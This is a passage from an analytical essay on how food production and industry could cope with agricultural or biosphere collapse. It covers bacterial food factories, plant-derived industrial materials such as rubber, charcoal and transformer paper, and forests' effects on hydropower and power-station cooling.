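Richards found much longer times. Synonym Bio, which helps develop microbial factories, drew up a schedule from equipment makers' quoted delivery times. A first plant would take almost 50 months and a repeat about 42. Emergency measures might cut these to 29 and 22 months, though Richards expects that some of the assumptions behind the faster times are unrealistic when hundreds of plants are built at once.

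Synonym Bio's schedule deserves more weight because it covers the specific machines a gas-fed plant needs. If it is right, these plants would provide no food in the first year. The United States could barely finish in time after a September disaster if everything went well, but would have years to spare after a December one.

#### Ways to gain time

Farm animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and another 9% goes to biofuels and other uses. Using all crops to feed people would increase the calories available by about 70%, enough for another four billion people. After a total crop failure, this would only make stored food last longer, but if some fields still produced, it could continue year after year. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that in a severe nuclear winter, redirecting crops, rationing and wasting less would raise the food supply from 15% to 51% of what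 the world needs.

Seaweed could also help, as long as the sea was still alive. The review describes a model in which seaweed farms expand in less than a year to produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie needs. The farms would need a huge amount of rope, and people can eat only limited amounts of untreated seaweed because of its iodine.

### Would it work in practice?

Building enough gas-fed factories to feed everyone would cost about $6.1 trillion at ALLFED's prices, or roughly 7% of world GDP. Construction would take more than twelve years at a spending rate of $489 billion a year. Building only enough to meet everyone's protein needs would cost $1.2 to $1.9 trillion.

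These prices may be too low. ALLFED assumes $481 million for a plant built around the clock, while Richards gives $753 million for one of about the same size. Fasihi and colleagues found that the actual costs of a hydrogen-fed plant were two to five times those in most earlier studies, which had often taken their figures from a methane plant design. If gas-fed plants also cost twice as much as expected, the same budget would buy half as many.

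Richards replies that industry can change direction quickly in an emergency. Within five months of the start of the COVID pandemic, for instance, a Ford parts factory had made 50,000 ventilators. A ventilator is far simpler, though, than a plant full of methane and oxygen, a mixture that can explode. A better answer is to build some of the plants beforehand. In Protein Production Technology's *The resilience revolution* (2026), Juan García Martínez of ALLFED argues that these technologies could also provide protein in ordinary times. On Richards's faster schedule, experience from building one plant would save about six months on the next, which could matter a great deal when the margin is so small.

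A diet of bacterial powder might also make people ill. García Martínez and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that people probably couldn't survive on it alone, and that no public study had measured how well humans absorb it. People have eaten a similar food, Quorn, for decades, but it is made from a fungus grown on sugar, not from bacteria. Mixing foods would help a lot. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that combinations of emergency foods could meet dietary guidelines well enough to keep people alive.

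Vitamins would be manageable if factories kept running. Industry makes about 140,000 tonnes of vitamin C a year, or

140 billion g ÷ 8 billion people ÷ 365 ≈ 0.048 g a day

which is 48 milligrams each, just above the 45 milligrams that the World Health Organization recommends for adults. But most manufacturers start from maize sugar, so they would have to switch to sugar from wood. Otherwise this replacement would fail along with the crops.

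Food also has to reach the people who need it. Dried powder keeps well and is easy to ship, and food made by the cheapest methods would cost little by rich countries' standards. García Martínez and colleagues estimate that a day's protein made from gas would cost $0.15 to $0.25, and a full day's calories as wood sugar $0.43 to $0.91. But hundreds of millions of people live on less than $3 a day, so even these prices would leave them little for anything else. Governments might also ban exports, as Russia did in 2010 after a harvest loss far smaller than a collapse of farming would cause.

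Public order is the hardest of these problems to quantify. Richards assumes that people stay at work and that the disaster damages only agriculture. Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, in *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures*, consider shortages severe enough to overwhelm governments and companies. Welders and gas engineers who cannot feed their families may leave, and the plants would then never open.

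A breakdown of industry would also reduce the remaining farms' output. Without fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation or machinery, yields would fall by about 35% for rice and 48% for maize, according to estimates in the 2025 review. ALLFED's main reply is to prepare in advance, with emergency plans, trial plants and agreements to keep trade open. This might well preserve order while people still expected food to arrive, but order would be much harder to restore after they lost that expectation.

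### Who would eat

Six months of food for eight billion people is four billion person-years. If everyone received an equal ration and no new food arrived, it would run out after six months, before the first plants opened. The same food could keep 1.1 billion people alive for three and a half years, which is ALLFED's best estimate of how long the plants would take to supply the world's protein. By then the plants would also provide about a quarter of the world's calories, enough for nearly two billion people.

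This crude arithmetic leaves out spoilage, wood sugar, seaweed and everything the plants made in the meantime, and Synonym Bio's schedule would make the wait longer. But it shows that the number of deaths would depend heavily on who held the food, as well as how much there was.

A small group with access to industry would be far better off. Ten million people who held 1% of the world's stocks would have about four years of food, long enough to build food factories even on a slow schedule. The factories would use a tiny share of the world's gas or electricity. An agricultural collapse that left industry running would therefore be very unlikely to starve everyone, though it could easily starve billions.

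The survivors would be people who owned grain, gas fields and factories, and anyone they chose to feed. If robots did the industrial work, the owners would lose a practical reason to feed anyone else. If AI systems controlled the factories, survival would also depend on whether those systems would feed people.

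## Plant and microbial materials in mining, energy and chipmaking

A factory that grows bacteria for food needs steel tanks, pumps and control chips, so it could feed people only if other industries kept running. Those industries still use many materials from plants and microbes, though nearly all have substitutes made from coal, oil, gas or minerals. The natural rubber in the heaviest tyres and the wood-fibre insulation in large power transformers would be the hardest to replace quickly.

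### How furnaces turn quartz into silicon

Almost all chips and solar panels start as quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. To get the silicon out, furnaces use carbon as a reductant, a substance that strips the oxygen from an ore:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

A silicon atom weighs 28.1 units and two carbon atoms weigh 24.0, so the minimum is

24.0 ÷ 28.1 ≈ 0.86 tonnes of carbon per tonne of silicon

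The carbon does not attack the quartz directly. Hoover, Bell and Rippy (2024), in *Emerging Technologies for Decarbonizing Silicon Production*, describe a process with two intermediate compounds:

1. Near the electrodes, at up to 2,000°C, quartz turns into silicon monoxide (SiO), a gas.
2. The gas rises into cooler material and reacts with carbon to form silicon carbide: SiO + 2C → SiC + CO.
3. The silicon carbide sinks and reacts with more of the gas to form liquid silicon: SiO + SiC → 2Si + CO.

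Some of the silicon monoxide escapes and burns to a fine dust. Let µ be the fraction of the silicon that ends up as metal. The overall reaction in Voldsund, Wegge and colleagues (2026), in *Pilot-Scale Silicon Production Using SiC as Reduction Material*, then implies that each tonne of silicon takes

0.43 × (1 + µ)/µ tonnes of carbon

The formula gives 0.86 tonnes of carbon per tonne of silicon if no silicon escapes, and 0.90 if a tenth does. Working furnaces fit this well. According to NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, a 35-megawatt furnace takes 2,800 kilograms of reactive carbon an hour and produces just over 3 tonnes of silicon, which is about 0.9 tonnes of carbon per tonne of silicon. The furnace also consumes 50 to 100 kilograms of carbon electrodes per tonne of silicon.

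#### Why the furnaces use wood

Most of the carbon comes from coal and coke. Hoover and colleagues put the share from charcoal and wood chips at about 10% to 20%. Operators add the charcoal and wood chips mainly to keep the furnace material loose so that gas can pass through it.

If the gas can't reach fresh carbon, it condenses into a sticky mixture of quartz and silicon that glues the lumps together. The mixture blocks the gas further, and the condensation releases about four times as much heat as the reaction with carbon, which makes the remaining gas harder to capture. Elkem, a Norwegian silicon producer, likewise says it doesn't use quartz sand because it would clog the furnace.

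Wood chips therefore serve both a mechanical and a chemical purpose. Elkem says that any type of carbon could work in principle. The obvious substitutes would be lumps of coke or briquettes of the right size and porosity. A plant that switched suddenly would probably lose some silicon and use more electricity while operators adjusted the mix.

Elkem's Limpio plant in Paraguay makes up to 11,000 tonnes a year of ferrosilicon, an alloy of iron and silicon, using only charcoal from its own eucalyptus trees instead of coal. Charcoal is weak and crumbles into dust that can block the flow of gas, so larger furnaces might need changes to run on it alone.

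#### Other ways to strip the oxygen

Most attempts to replace coal in silicon furnaces aim to cut carbon dioxide emissions, but they also show to what extent industry could make silicon without wood or coal.

Elkem is testing a process that makes silicon carbide in one reactor and silicon in another. Voldsund and colleagues, who work for the company, ran five trials in a small furnace and raised silicon carbide's share of the intended carbon supply to about 60%. The best trial recovered 92% of the silicon, measured by the metal tapped, and used 11.8 megawatt-hours per tonne, both normal for a commercial furnace. But each trial lasted only four or five days, and the reference mix contained wood chips, so the trials did not show that a furnace can run without wood.

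Splitting the process does not reduce the carbon it needs, but about two-thirds of the carbon would leave as nearly pure carbon monoxide. Elkem hopes to react this gas with hydrogen to make methane, then crack the methane into solid carbon and hydrogen. The plant could then keep reusing the same carbon, with electricity and hydrogen replacing coal.

Aluminium can also remove the oxygen from quartz, using about 1.3 tonnes of aluminium per tonne of silicon. Smelters usually consume about 0.4 tonnes of carbon per tonne of new aluminium, so making a tonne of silicon with new aluminium would still take about half a tonne of carbon. *Silicon via aluminothermic reduction of quartz in slag*, from the EU's research information service CORDIS, describes an EU project that avoids this by using secondary aluminium. CORDIS presents the project as the breakthrough the industry needs, but Hoover and colleagues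 class the method as laboratory-scale.

Hydrogen alone reduces quartz poorly, and at normal pressure the reaction would need temperatures above 2,400°C. Magnesium works much better, and in one laboratory test it reduced all the quartz within 20 minutes at 1,000°C. However, it is expensive and leaves by-products.

Silicon producers could avoid carbon most completely by using an electric current in molten salt to remove the oxygen from quartz. Laboratory cells do this at 500 to 900°C. With a titanium oxide electrode they need no carbon, and the reported energy use is 7 to 9 kWh per kilogram of silicon, compared with 11 to 13 for a furnace. However, the cells are slow, and nobody has built one at industrial scale.

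### The carbon in the world's chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), a US trade group, forecast that chipmakers would need 33,500 tonnes of polysilicon, a highly purified silicon, in 2025, and that solar panel makers would need 41 times as much. Chip-grade polysilicon has to be at least 99.999999999% pure, which is higher than the purity solar panels need.

At 0.9 tonnes of carbon per tonne of silicon, chips would need

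33,500 × 0.9 ≈ 30,000 tonnes of carbon a year

Shipments of finished wafers, the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips, give a rough check on the forecast. SEMI (2026), another trade group, put them at 12,973 million square inches in 2025, or 8.4 million square metres. If all the wafers were 0.775 millimetres thick, the standard for the largest size, they would contain about 15,000 tonnes of silicon. That is a little under half the forecast, and the gap is plausible because sawing, grinding and trimming waste a lot of the crystal.

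The world harvested 9.9 billion tonnes of primary crops in 2023, according to FAO. That is about 330,000 times the weight of the carbon used to make chip-grade silicon. Cereals alone came to 3.1 billion tonnes in 2024, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025), or about 100,000 times the weight of the carbon. Even if refining wasted half the silicon from the furnace, these ratios would only halve.

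If wood chips and charcoal provide 10% to 20% of the carbon, chipmaking depends on only 3,000 to 6,000 tonnes of carbon from living trees. Supplying all 30,000 tonnes from trees would take about 38,000 tonnes of charcoal, made from roughly 150,000 tonnes of dry wood. A good eucalyptus plantation grows about 15 tonnes of dry wood per hectare a year, so 100 square kilometres would be enough.

Coal would be an even easier source of carbon. Roughly 50,000 tonnes would contain this much, and the world mines about 9 billion tonnes a year, so digging it up would take about three minutes.

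Refining silicon after it leaves the furnace needs no further reductant from plants or coal. *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study for the polysilicon maker Wacker, describes the usual method: the refinery reacts the silicon with hydrogen chloride to form a liquid that boils at 32°C, distils the liquid about five times, and uses hydrogen to deposit pure silicon from it on hot rods. Electrolysers could supply the hydrogen.

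Chips are a tiny part of the silicon industry. Most silicon metal goes into aluminium alloys, silicones and solar panels. The US Geological Survey's *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026) puts world output of the metal in 2025, excluding the United States, at about 4.6 million tonnes. At about 0.9 tonnes of carbon per tonne of silicon, this took about 4.1 million tonnes of carbon, less than a two-thousandth of the weight of the world's crop harvest.

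### Rubber for the heaviest tyres

Rubber plantations produced about 15.0 million tonnes of natural rubber in 2025, according to European Rubber Journal's *ANRPC expects slight growth in natural rubber supply, demand in ’26* (2026). Factories already make slightly more synthetic rubber than that. Macplas' *A market in pause* (2026) gives 31.5 million tonnes for both kinds combined.

Natural rubber is hardest to replace where tyres carry extreme loads. A large mining truck can put more than 80 tonnes on each tyre, and an aircraft tyre must spin up from rest to over 200 kilometres an hour in an instant on landing. Natural rubber's long molecules are almost perfectly regular, so they line up and form tiny crystals when the rubber stretches. Crystals at the tip of a crack slow its growth. Natural rubber also heats up less than most synthetic rubbers when it bends repeatedly.

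The closest substitute for natural rubber is synthetic polyisoprene, made from oil or gas. It has the same basic molecule, but its chains are slightly less regular and it lacks natural rubber's proteins and fats, so it usually crystallises less readily and tears more easily. The Soviet Union built a large polyisoprene industry to avoid relying on imported natural rubber, which is a good sign that industry could manage with the synthetic version.

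#### If leaf blight reached Asia

The world could lose most of its natural rubber to South American leaf blight, a fungal disease that makes rubber trees drop their young leaves and kills them after repeated attacks. Henry Ford tried to grow rubber in the Brazilian Amazon from the late 1920s, but the blight ruined his plantations. Asia now grows over 80% of the world's natural rubber, largely from trees with little resistance, and has so far kept the disease out.

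If the blight destroyed every rubber tree in Asia, newly planted resistant trees would take about seven years to produce rubber. Africa and Latin America would still produce perhaps 2 million tonnes a year.

The heaviest tyres need much less than that. With rough assumptions about the world's fleets,

aircraft: 25,000 airliners × 60 tyres a year × 50 kg of natural rubber = 75,000 tonnes

mining: 50,000 large trucks × 6 tyres a year × 1.2 tonnes = 360,000 tonnes

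The total is about 435,000 tonnes, or 3% of today's output. Either estimate could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion. Mining companies and airlines could outbid most other buyers, and car tyres could be made with more synthetic rubber. Tyres would get more expensive and many farmers would lose their livelihoods, but mines and airports would probably stay open.

In a near-total collapse no rubber trees would be left, and industry would have to rely on stocks while it switched to synthetic polyisoprene. World stocks are hard to measure. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Monthly Rubber Statistics, February 2026* (2026) reports stocks of 140,000 tonnes in Malaysia, enough for two and a half months at that month's rate of use and export, about 55,000 tonnes. Malaysia processes and trades a lot of rubber, so other countries may hold less. World consumption also exceeded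 production by about 0.3 million tonnes in 2025, based on the figure of 15.34 million tonnes in European Rubber Journal's *ANRPC* (2026).

A stockpile of natural rubber equal to one month's normal world use, about 1.3 million tonnes, could supply the heaviest tyres for three years if it were rationed.

The United States switched quickly to synthetic rubber during the Second World War. Japan's conquests in 1941 and 1942 cut the country off from most of its natural rubber, and its output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tonnes in 1941 to more than 800,000 in 1945. Heavy truck and aircraft tyres were the hardest to convert, and manufacturers kept blending scarce natural rubber into them. Synthetic polyisoprene, which became a commercial product only after the war, would make those tyres easier to convert. Factories now make several hundred thousand tonnes of it a year, so they could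 supply enough for the heaviest tyres, though most of it already goes to other uses.

### Paper inside transformers

A power transformer changes the voltage of electricity between the power station and the user. Manufacturers wrap its copper windings in paper made from wood pulp, add thick pressed board to hold them apart, and fill the tank with oil. The paper and oil together prevent a short circuit. A large transformer may contain ten tonnes of paper and board, and manufacturers probably use roughly 200,000 tonnes a year worldwide.

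The best substitute is aramid paper, made from petrochemicals. It withstands much higher temperatures, and some railway locomotives and mobile substations already use it. But it costs many times as much, only a few companies make it, and the largest high-voltage transformers would need new designs and tests. For smaller transformers, cast plastic resin can replace both paper and oil.

The grid could run for years on its installed transformers without new paper. If transformers last 40 years on average, a three-year halt in production would prevent the replacement of about 3/40, or 7.5%, of them, and operators could run many of these for longer. But the grid could hardly grow, which would be a serious problem for a robotic industrial base that had to build copies of itself.

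Even a near-total collapse of the biosphere would leave plenty of wood for the paper. Papermakers would need perhaps half a million tonnes of dead timber a year, less than a thousandth of what foresters now cut for industry. Timber stays usable for decades if kept dry, so papermakers could go a long time without living trees, provided someone kept a pulp mill open for such a small market.

### Rosin, activated carbon and other small purchases

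Solder joins the parts on a circuit board, and it sticks only to clean metal. Rosin, a resin from pine trees, melts as the solder heats up, and its acids dissolve the oxide on the copper. When the rosin cools, it forms a hard coating that doesn't conduct electricity. Pine trees and pulp mills supply over a million tonnes of rosin a year. Most of it goes into glue, ink and paper, and only a small part is used in solder.

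Manufacturers can replace the rosin in solder flux with synthetic resins and acids, or solder in a gas that removes oxide from the metal. They may then have to wash the circuit boards more carefully, because some substitutes leave corrosive residues. Sealed rosin keeps for years, so a company could stockpile it cheaply.

Activated carbon is full of tiny pores that trap impurities. Chip plants use it to clean water, other factories use it to clean gases, and gold mines use it to collect dissolved gold. The world makes around 2 million tonnes a year, partly from coconut shells and wood. Coal is already a major source and would work for most purposes. Gold mines prefer coconut shell carbon because it is hard and wears away slowly, so they might lose some gold with a softer kind. Operators can also reheat used carbon to clean out the pores, which makes any stock last longer.

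Iron mines use maize starch to separate ore from waste rock, and drilling companies thicken fluids with guar gum, which comes from a bean grown mainly in India. Chipmakers print circuits using light-sensitive coatings, some of which are dissolved in ethyl lactate, a solvent made from fermented sugar. Other coatings already use petrochemical solvents. Synthetic polymers can replace much of the starch and gum, although mines might recover less ore until they found the right dose.

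Nobody outside the industry can draw up a complete list of the plant and microbial materials used in chipmaking. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study which found that 33% of the chemical products at the chipmaking workplaces it surveyed contained at least one trade-secret ingredient. Most of those ingredients probably come from petrochemicals or minerals, but some may be made from plant oils or fermented sugar.

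### Microbes that dissolve copper ore

Miners pile low-grade copper ore in heaps and trickle acid over it. Bacteria in the heap get energy by oxidizing dissolved iron. The oxidized iron reacts with the copper minerals, which dissolves the copper and returns the iron to the form the bacteria can use again. By common estimates, 10% to 20% of the world's mined copper, or about 2 to 5 million tonnes a year, comes from heaps where microbes help.

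These bacteria don't need plants or sunlight. They build their cells from carbon dioxide and live on iron and sulphur in the rock. They need oxygen, but it would not run short. They would probably survive even a near-total collapse of the biosphere, so they are the biological input that industry is least likely to lose. Without them, miners could still grind and smelt richer ores, but they would use more energy and leave much of the low-grade copper behind.

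### Charcoal, timber and fuel

Some Brazilian ironmakers use charcoal as a reductant because Brazil has large eucalyptus plantations and little coal suitable for coke. They use roughly 5 million tonnes of charcoal a year to make less than 1% of the world's iron. They could switch to coke, which most of the world's ironmakers already use, but they would have to import it, remove more sulphur from the iron and adapt their furnaces.

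Timber is by far the most used of these materials by weight. Foresters cut around a billion tonnes a year for uses other than fuel, mostly buildings, furniture and paper. Mines use it to support tunnels, railways lay track on it, and warehouses stack goods on wooden pallets. Steel, concrete and plastic can do all of this, often better, but they usually take more energy to make.

Losing biofuels would barely affect machines. Biofuels supply about 4% of transport energy, and engines that burn them can run on petrol or diesel instead with few or no changes. Electric motors need none of these fuels.

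The table puts the main materials together. Figures marked "about" are rough estimates.

| Material and job | Tonnes a year | Best substitute | Penalty | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood chips and charcoal in silicon furnaces | 0.4–0.8 million of carbon | Coke lumps or briquettes | Lower yield and more electricity at first | Short in the yard, decades in stored timber |
| Natural rubber in tyres and other goods | 15.0 million, with about 0.4 million in the heaviest tyres | Synthetic polyisoprene | Tyres wear out or overheat sooner | Months, or years if rationed |
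| Wood-fibre insulation in transformers | About 0.2 million | Aramid paper, or resin in small units | Much higher cost and new designs | Years, because old transformers keep working |
| Pine rosin, partly for solder | Over 1 million | Synthetic resins and acids | More washing and testing | Years if sealed |
| Activated carbon from shells and wood | About 1 million | Activated carbon from coal | Small, except in gold mining | Months, longer with reheating |
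| Microbes in copper heaps | No tonnage; they help produce 2–5 million of copper | Grinding and smelting | More energy, less usable ore | They reproduce in the heap |
| Charcoal in Brazilian iron | About 5 million | Coke | Imports, sulphur, furnace changes | Weeks to months |
| Timber | About 1 billion | Steel, concrete, plastic | More energy and cost | Decades in existing structures |
| Biofuels | About 150 million | Petrol, diesel, electricity | Very small | Weeks |

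### Essential or merely the cheapest?

A silicon furnace cannot run without carbon, but the carbon doesn't have to come from wood, since most of it already comes from coal and coke. Charcoal in ironmaking and most plant-based activated carbon also seem to be chosen for price or convenience, because other factories routinely use fossil materials for the same jobs. The same applies to timber and biofuels.

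Natural rubber is, in practice, essential to the heaviest tyres today. If it vanished tomorrow, tyre makers would not have enough tested polyisoprene compounds to replace it, and mines would start parking trucks as their tyres wore out. The insulation in the largest transformers is in a similar position. Several years of investment would probably make both replaceable.

Tonnage matters more here than cost, because an essential input is much easier to store when little of it is needed. A warehouse could hold the wood chips needed for a year of the world's chip-grade silicon production, but not a year of the world's food.

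### Why fossil stocks cover most gaps

Living things supply industry mostly with carbon, as a fuel, as a reductant, or in long molecules such as rubber and cellulose. Coal, oil and gas also contain carbon, which chemists know how to rearrange into other molecules. Minerals can replace plant and microbial materials in many of the remaining uses. For example, concrete can replace timber in beams and railway sleepers.

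Materials in machines are also easier to replace than the nutrients people need. The body requires specific molecules, which is why the food factories described earlier struggle to make a full diet. A transformer's insulation can be cellulose, aramid or resin, as long as it survives the heat and passes its tests.

Replacing most of these materials would take little raw material compared with what industry already extracts. If it took 3 tonnes of oil to make a tonne of polyisoprene, replacing all natural rubber would take 45 million tonnes of oil a year, or 1% of world production. Replacing the wood in every silicon furnace would take less than a million tonnes of carbon a year, about a ten-thousandth of world coal production. Timber is the only one of these materials used in large enough quantities to strain the industries that would have to replace it, and much of it goes into things that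 machine industry doesn't depend on, such as houses.

Fossil fuel stocks will run out eventually, but coal reserves would last more than a century at today's rate of use, and industry burns most of that coal. A robotic industrial base powered by sunlight or uranium could keep fossil carbon for materials, which would make it last far longer. It could also make carbon compounds from carbon dioxide and hydrogen, but this would take a lot of electricity.

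Many coal mines depend on trucks with giant rubber tyres, so industry needs rubber to get the coal and oil from which it would make synthetic rubber. Between about 2005 and 2008, a mining boom raised demand for giant tyres above supply. Mine operators parked some trucks, improved their roads and drove more slowly to make tyres last, and output continued. The shortage was partial, and it ended when tyre makers built more factories. A complete loss of supply would be harder to manage, but the shortage suggests that mines would slow down before they stopped.

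### One missing part

The best argument against this optimism is that a substitute that works in principle may need long testing before a factory can use it. Chips are the clearest example. The Semiconductor Industry Association explains that both the chipmaker and its customer have to approve the silicon wafers, because a trace of the wrong impurity can ruin a chip. Car makers commonly require chips to survive 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at high temperature, and a failure means starting again. Aircraft tyres have to pass tests of repeated take-offs and landings before regulators allow them. Transformer insulation has to last for decades, and even accelerated ageing tests can take many months.

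Polysilicon producers with money and experience can still fail. Schnebele reports that one US producer decided to close its plant at the end of 2024 after failing to meet the quality and volume its customer required. Two companies, Wacker and Hemlock, hold about three-quarters of the market for chip-grade polysilicon.

These delays matter because industry needs many parts at once. If engineers work on all the substitutes at the same time, the length of the stoppage is

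max(Tᵢ − Bᵢ, 0)

taken over every essential input *i*, where *T* is the time it takes to replace the input and *B* is its buffer. Suppose that a factory can replace its flux in 6 months and its tyres in 36, and holds 12 months' supply of each. The flux causes no stoppage, but the tyres stop the factory for 24 months. Buying more flux would not help at all.

A long list of inputs also makes it more likely that at least one can't be replaced in time. If a chipmaker had to replace 100 materials, and each replacement had an independent 99% chance of succeeding before stocks ran out, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% each, it would be 90%. Trade-secret ingredients add to the risk, because a chipmaker may not know that a supplier depends on a plant oil until deliveries stop.

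Real shortages have usually turned out better than this arithmetic suggests. In 2012 an explosion at a German chemical works cut off much of the world's supply of an ingredient for nylon-12, a plastic used in car fuel and brake lines. Car makers feared that production would stop. They agreed to share and speed up their tests of replacements, which normally take years but can take months when everyone needs the results. They switched some parts to other plastics, including one made from castor oil, and kept most assembly lines running.

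But in 2012 the rest of the economy was healthy, and the car makers had to replace only one material. A near-total collapse of the biosphere would remove every plant-based material at once, and the engineers who run the tests would be short of food. Industry would be much safer if it had already stored a few years' supply of rubber, rosin and insulating paper, which is affordable because the tonnages are small. An agricultural collapse would disrupt the supply of industrial materials less, since rubber trees and pines might survive even if wheat and rice failed.

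## What ecosystems do for industry's water, power and climate

A factory can store several years' supply of rubber or rosin, but not of river water or mild weather, which both depend partly on living systems. Without those systems, rivers would be muddier and their flow less steady, and the planet would get hotter over decades and centuries. Mines and chip plants could adapt fairly cheaply by using seawater and recycling more water. Hydroelectric plants would find it harder to adapt because their dams can't be moved to wetter valleys.

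### How plants change a river

Over a year or more, a river carries whatever rain doesn't evaporate:

river flow = rainfall − evaporation

Evaporation here includes the water that plants take up through their roots and release through their leaves. Trees usually release more than grass or crops because they have deeper roots and keep their leaves longer. If people clear forest from the land that drains into a river and rainfall stays the same, the river will carry more water. *Impacts of LULC and climate changes on hydropower generation and development*, a review of research on land use and dams, cites a case in which an increase in forest reduced yearly river flow by up to 15%.

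The extra water often arrives as floods, because more of the rain runs straight off bare ground. A dam with a small reservoir has to let much of a flood go past its turbines, and then has less water in the dry season. Forests reduce ordinary floods more than extreme ones, because several days of heavy rain saturate the soil.

Mud from bare slopes also washes into rivers and settles behind dams. A reservoir that loses 0.5% of its original capacity to mud each year lasts 200 years, or 40 if erosion rises fivefold. Grit wears away turbine blades and blocks cooling pipes, and landslides can cut off a mine or damage the dams that hold its waste. Engineers know how to dredge reservoirs and shore up slopes, so these problems mostly cost money.

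### Belo Monte and the forest upwind

Clearing enough forest changes rainfall. The Amazon recycles much of its own rain, so clearing forest in the east can dry out land further west and south.

Stickler, Coe and colleagues (2013), in *Dependence of hydropower energy generation on forests in the Amazon Basin*, modelled how deforestation would affect river flow at Belo Monte, a huge dam complex that Brazil was then building on the Xingu River. If rainfall stayed the same, clearing 20% of the Xingu basin raised the river's flow by 4% to 8%, and clearing 40% raised it by 10% to 12%. When the model included the rain lost to clearing across the whole Amazon, the flow fell by 6% to 36%, so planners who looked only at the dam's own basin would have wrongly expected deforestation to increase it.

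The researchers also simulated a future in which 40% of the forest was gone by 2050. Belo Monte then produced 25% of its maximum output and 60% of what the industry had projected. The first figure sounds worse than it is, because no one expected the plant to run flat out all year. Together the two figures imply a projection of

0.25 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 42% of maximum output

so the loss is 17 percentage points, not 75. In Scientific American's account of the study, the season of high flow shrinks to about March to May, and the April peak falls by roughly a third. Belo Monte has a small reservoir for its size, so it can't save much of the wet season's water for later.

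The 40% scenario now looks pessimistic. People have cleared about 17% of the Amazon. At the illustrative rate of 10,000 square kilometres a year used earlier, the total would reach only about 21% by 2050, so losing 40% by then would require a large dieback.

#### Measuring the effect from wind records

Newer studies use weather records to estimate how much power the dams have already lost. Araujo (2023), in *The Value of Tropical Forests to Hydropower*, used this method:

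1. Pick a place and a month, and use wind data to trace the air backwards, hour by hour, for up to five days.
2. Count how many squares of forest the air crossed on its way.
3. Estimate how much more rain falls when the air has crossed more forest, by fitting the equation rainfall = α + β × forest crossed + γ × distance over land + error.
4. Calculate how much rain would have fallen if nobody had cleared any forest since 1985, and convert the difference into river flow and electricity.

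Winds and forest cover both change, so the air reaching a given place has crossed more forest at some times than at others. Araujo uses this variation to estimate β, the effect of forest on rain, separately for each month of the year.

He found that clearing since 1985 had cut rainfall in the state of Mato Grosso by 13% in the dry season and 8% in the wet season. At Teles Pires, a large dam in the state, potential generation was 2.5% to 10% lower on average. The loss was worth about $21 million a year, or a tenth of the dam's revenue.

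Araujo calls his results a lower bound because clearing also reduces rain through local effects that the model leaves out. They may not be a lower bound, because the model also leaves out the extra runoff from cleared land inside the basin, which Stickler and colleagues found could be considerable.

Pinto and Arbache (2025), in *Deforestation Cuts the Lights*, applied the method to Brazil's two biggest hydroelectric plants. They estimated that Itaipu, which is more than 1,000 kilometres outside the Amazon, loses about 1,380 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or million kWh) a year, and that Belo Monte loses 2,400 GWh. By their figures for 2023, these losses were about 1.7% of Itaipu's output and 6.4% of Belo Monte's. Together they equal 0.7% of the electricity Brazil uses.

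The Belo Monte figure is an average over 2002 to 2022, but the plant didn't open until 2016, so for most of those years it had no output to lose. The figure is better read as what the plant would lose in a typical year.

Other evidence supports the direction of the effect. Baker, Smith and Veiga (2026), in *Quantifying tropical forest rainfall generation*, combined earlier studies and estimated that each square metre of Amazon forest adds 300 litres of rain a year to the region, give or take 110. Constantino (2026), in *Deforestation in the Amazon raises the surface temperature by 3 °C*, describes satellite data showing 25% less rain in heavily cleared areas than in well-forested ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of clearing somewhat, since farmers may prefer to clear land that was already drier.

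*Interpretable rainfall modelling reveals rapid reorganisation of Amazonian rainfall under vegetation loss* (2026) predicts that vegetation loss would reduce rain over the Amazon basin as a whole but increase it in parts of the south and on the north-eastern coast, so not every dam would lose water. Still, 17 of Brazil's 20 largest hydroelectric plants lie in the path of the moist winds from the Amazon, according to Climate Policy Initiative's *Cutting Down the Hydropower Plants* (2024). Brazil has a scheme under which dams with spare output compensate those that fall short, but Pinto and Arbache point out that it can't help much if most of the dams fall short at once.

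Hydropower supplies about a seventh of the world's electricity. Losing part of it would harm Brazil, which gets 60% of its electricity from hydropower, but would not stop industry worldwide.

### Cooling power stations

Most other large power stations boil water to drive a turbine, then have to get rid of the leftover heat. A nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a plant that generates 1 gigawatt has to dispose of 2 gigawatts. If it pumps river water through once and warms it by 10°C, it needs

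2,000,000,000 watts ÷ (4,190 × 10) ≈ 48,000 kilograms a second

or 48 cubic metres, the flow of a small river. A cooling tower evaporates the water instead, which carries away far more heat per kilogram. It uses up about 0.8 cubic metres a second. Air-cooled plants need almost no water, but they cost more to build and lose output on hot days. Solar panels and wind turbines need no cooling water at all.

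In August 2026 a heatwave and record-low water on the Danube forced Romania to shut its last working reactor at Cernavodă. The plant's two reactors normally generate about a fifth of the country's electricity. Nuclear News' *Cernavoda, Paks, Gravelines plants suffer as European heat wave impacts water sources* (2026) reports that Romania had tried to keep the plant running by blasting the riverbed to divert water towards it. Hungary, whose only nuclear plant was running at reduced power, brought in two 80-metre barges that it could sink to raise the river's level.

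This shows how much a riverside power station depends on the weather. It is weak evidence that the station depends on living things, because no one has traced the low water to a loss of forests or wetlands.

Some limits on power station cooling exist to protect nature. French reactors on rivers had to cut output in the same heatwave because discharging more hot water would have harmed the environment, according to Farhat (2026), in *Jellyfish swarms knock out 3.2 gigawatts of French nuclear power*. The operators could have run the plants harder if they had disregarded that harm. A machine industry on a dead planet would have no such reason to cut output, though warmer water would still make its turbines less efficient.

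### Jellyfish and algae

Living things can also disrupt industry. The Gravelines nuclear plant on France's northern coast cools its six reactors with seawater. On 10 and 11 August 2025, a swarm of jellyfish clogged the rotating filters that keep debris out of the pumps, and four reactors shut down automatically. The other two were already off for maintenance, so the whole plant stopped, as AFP's *Jellyfish force French nuclear plant shutdown* (2025) reported.

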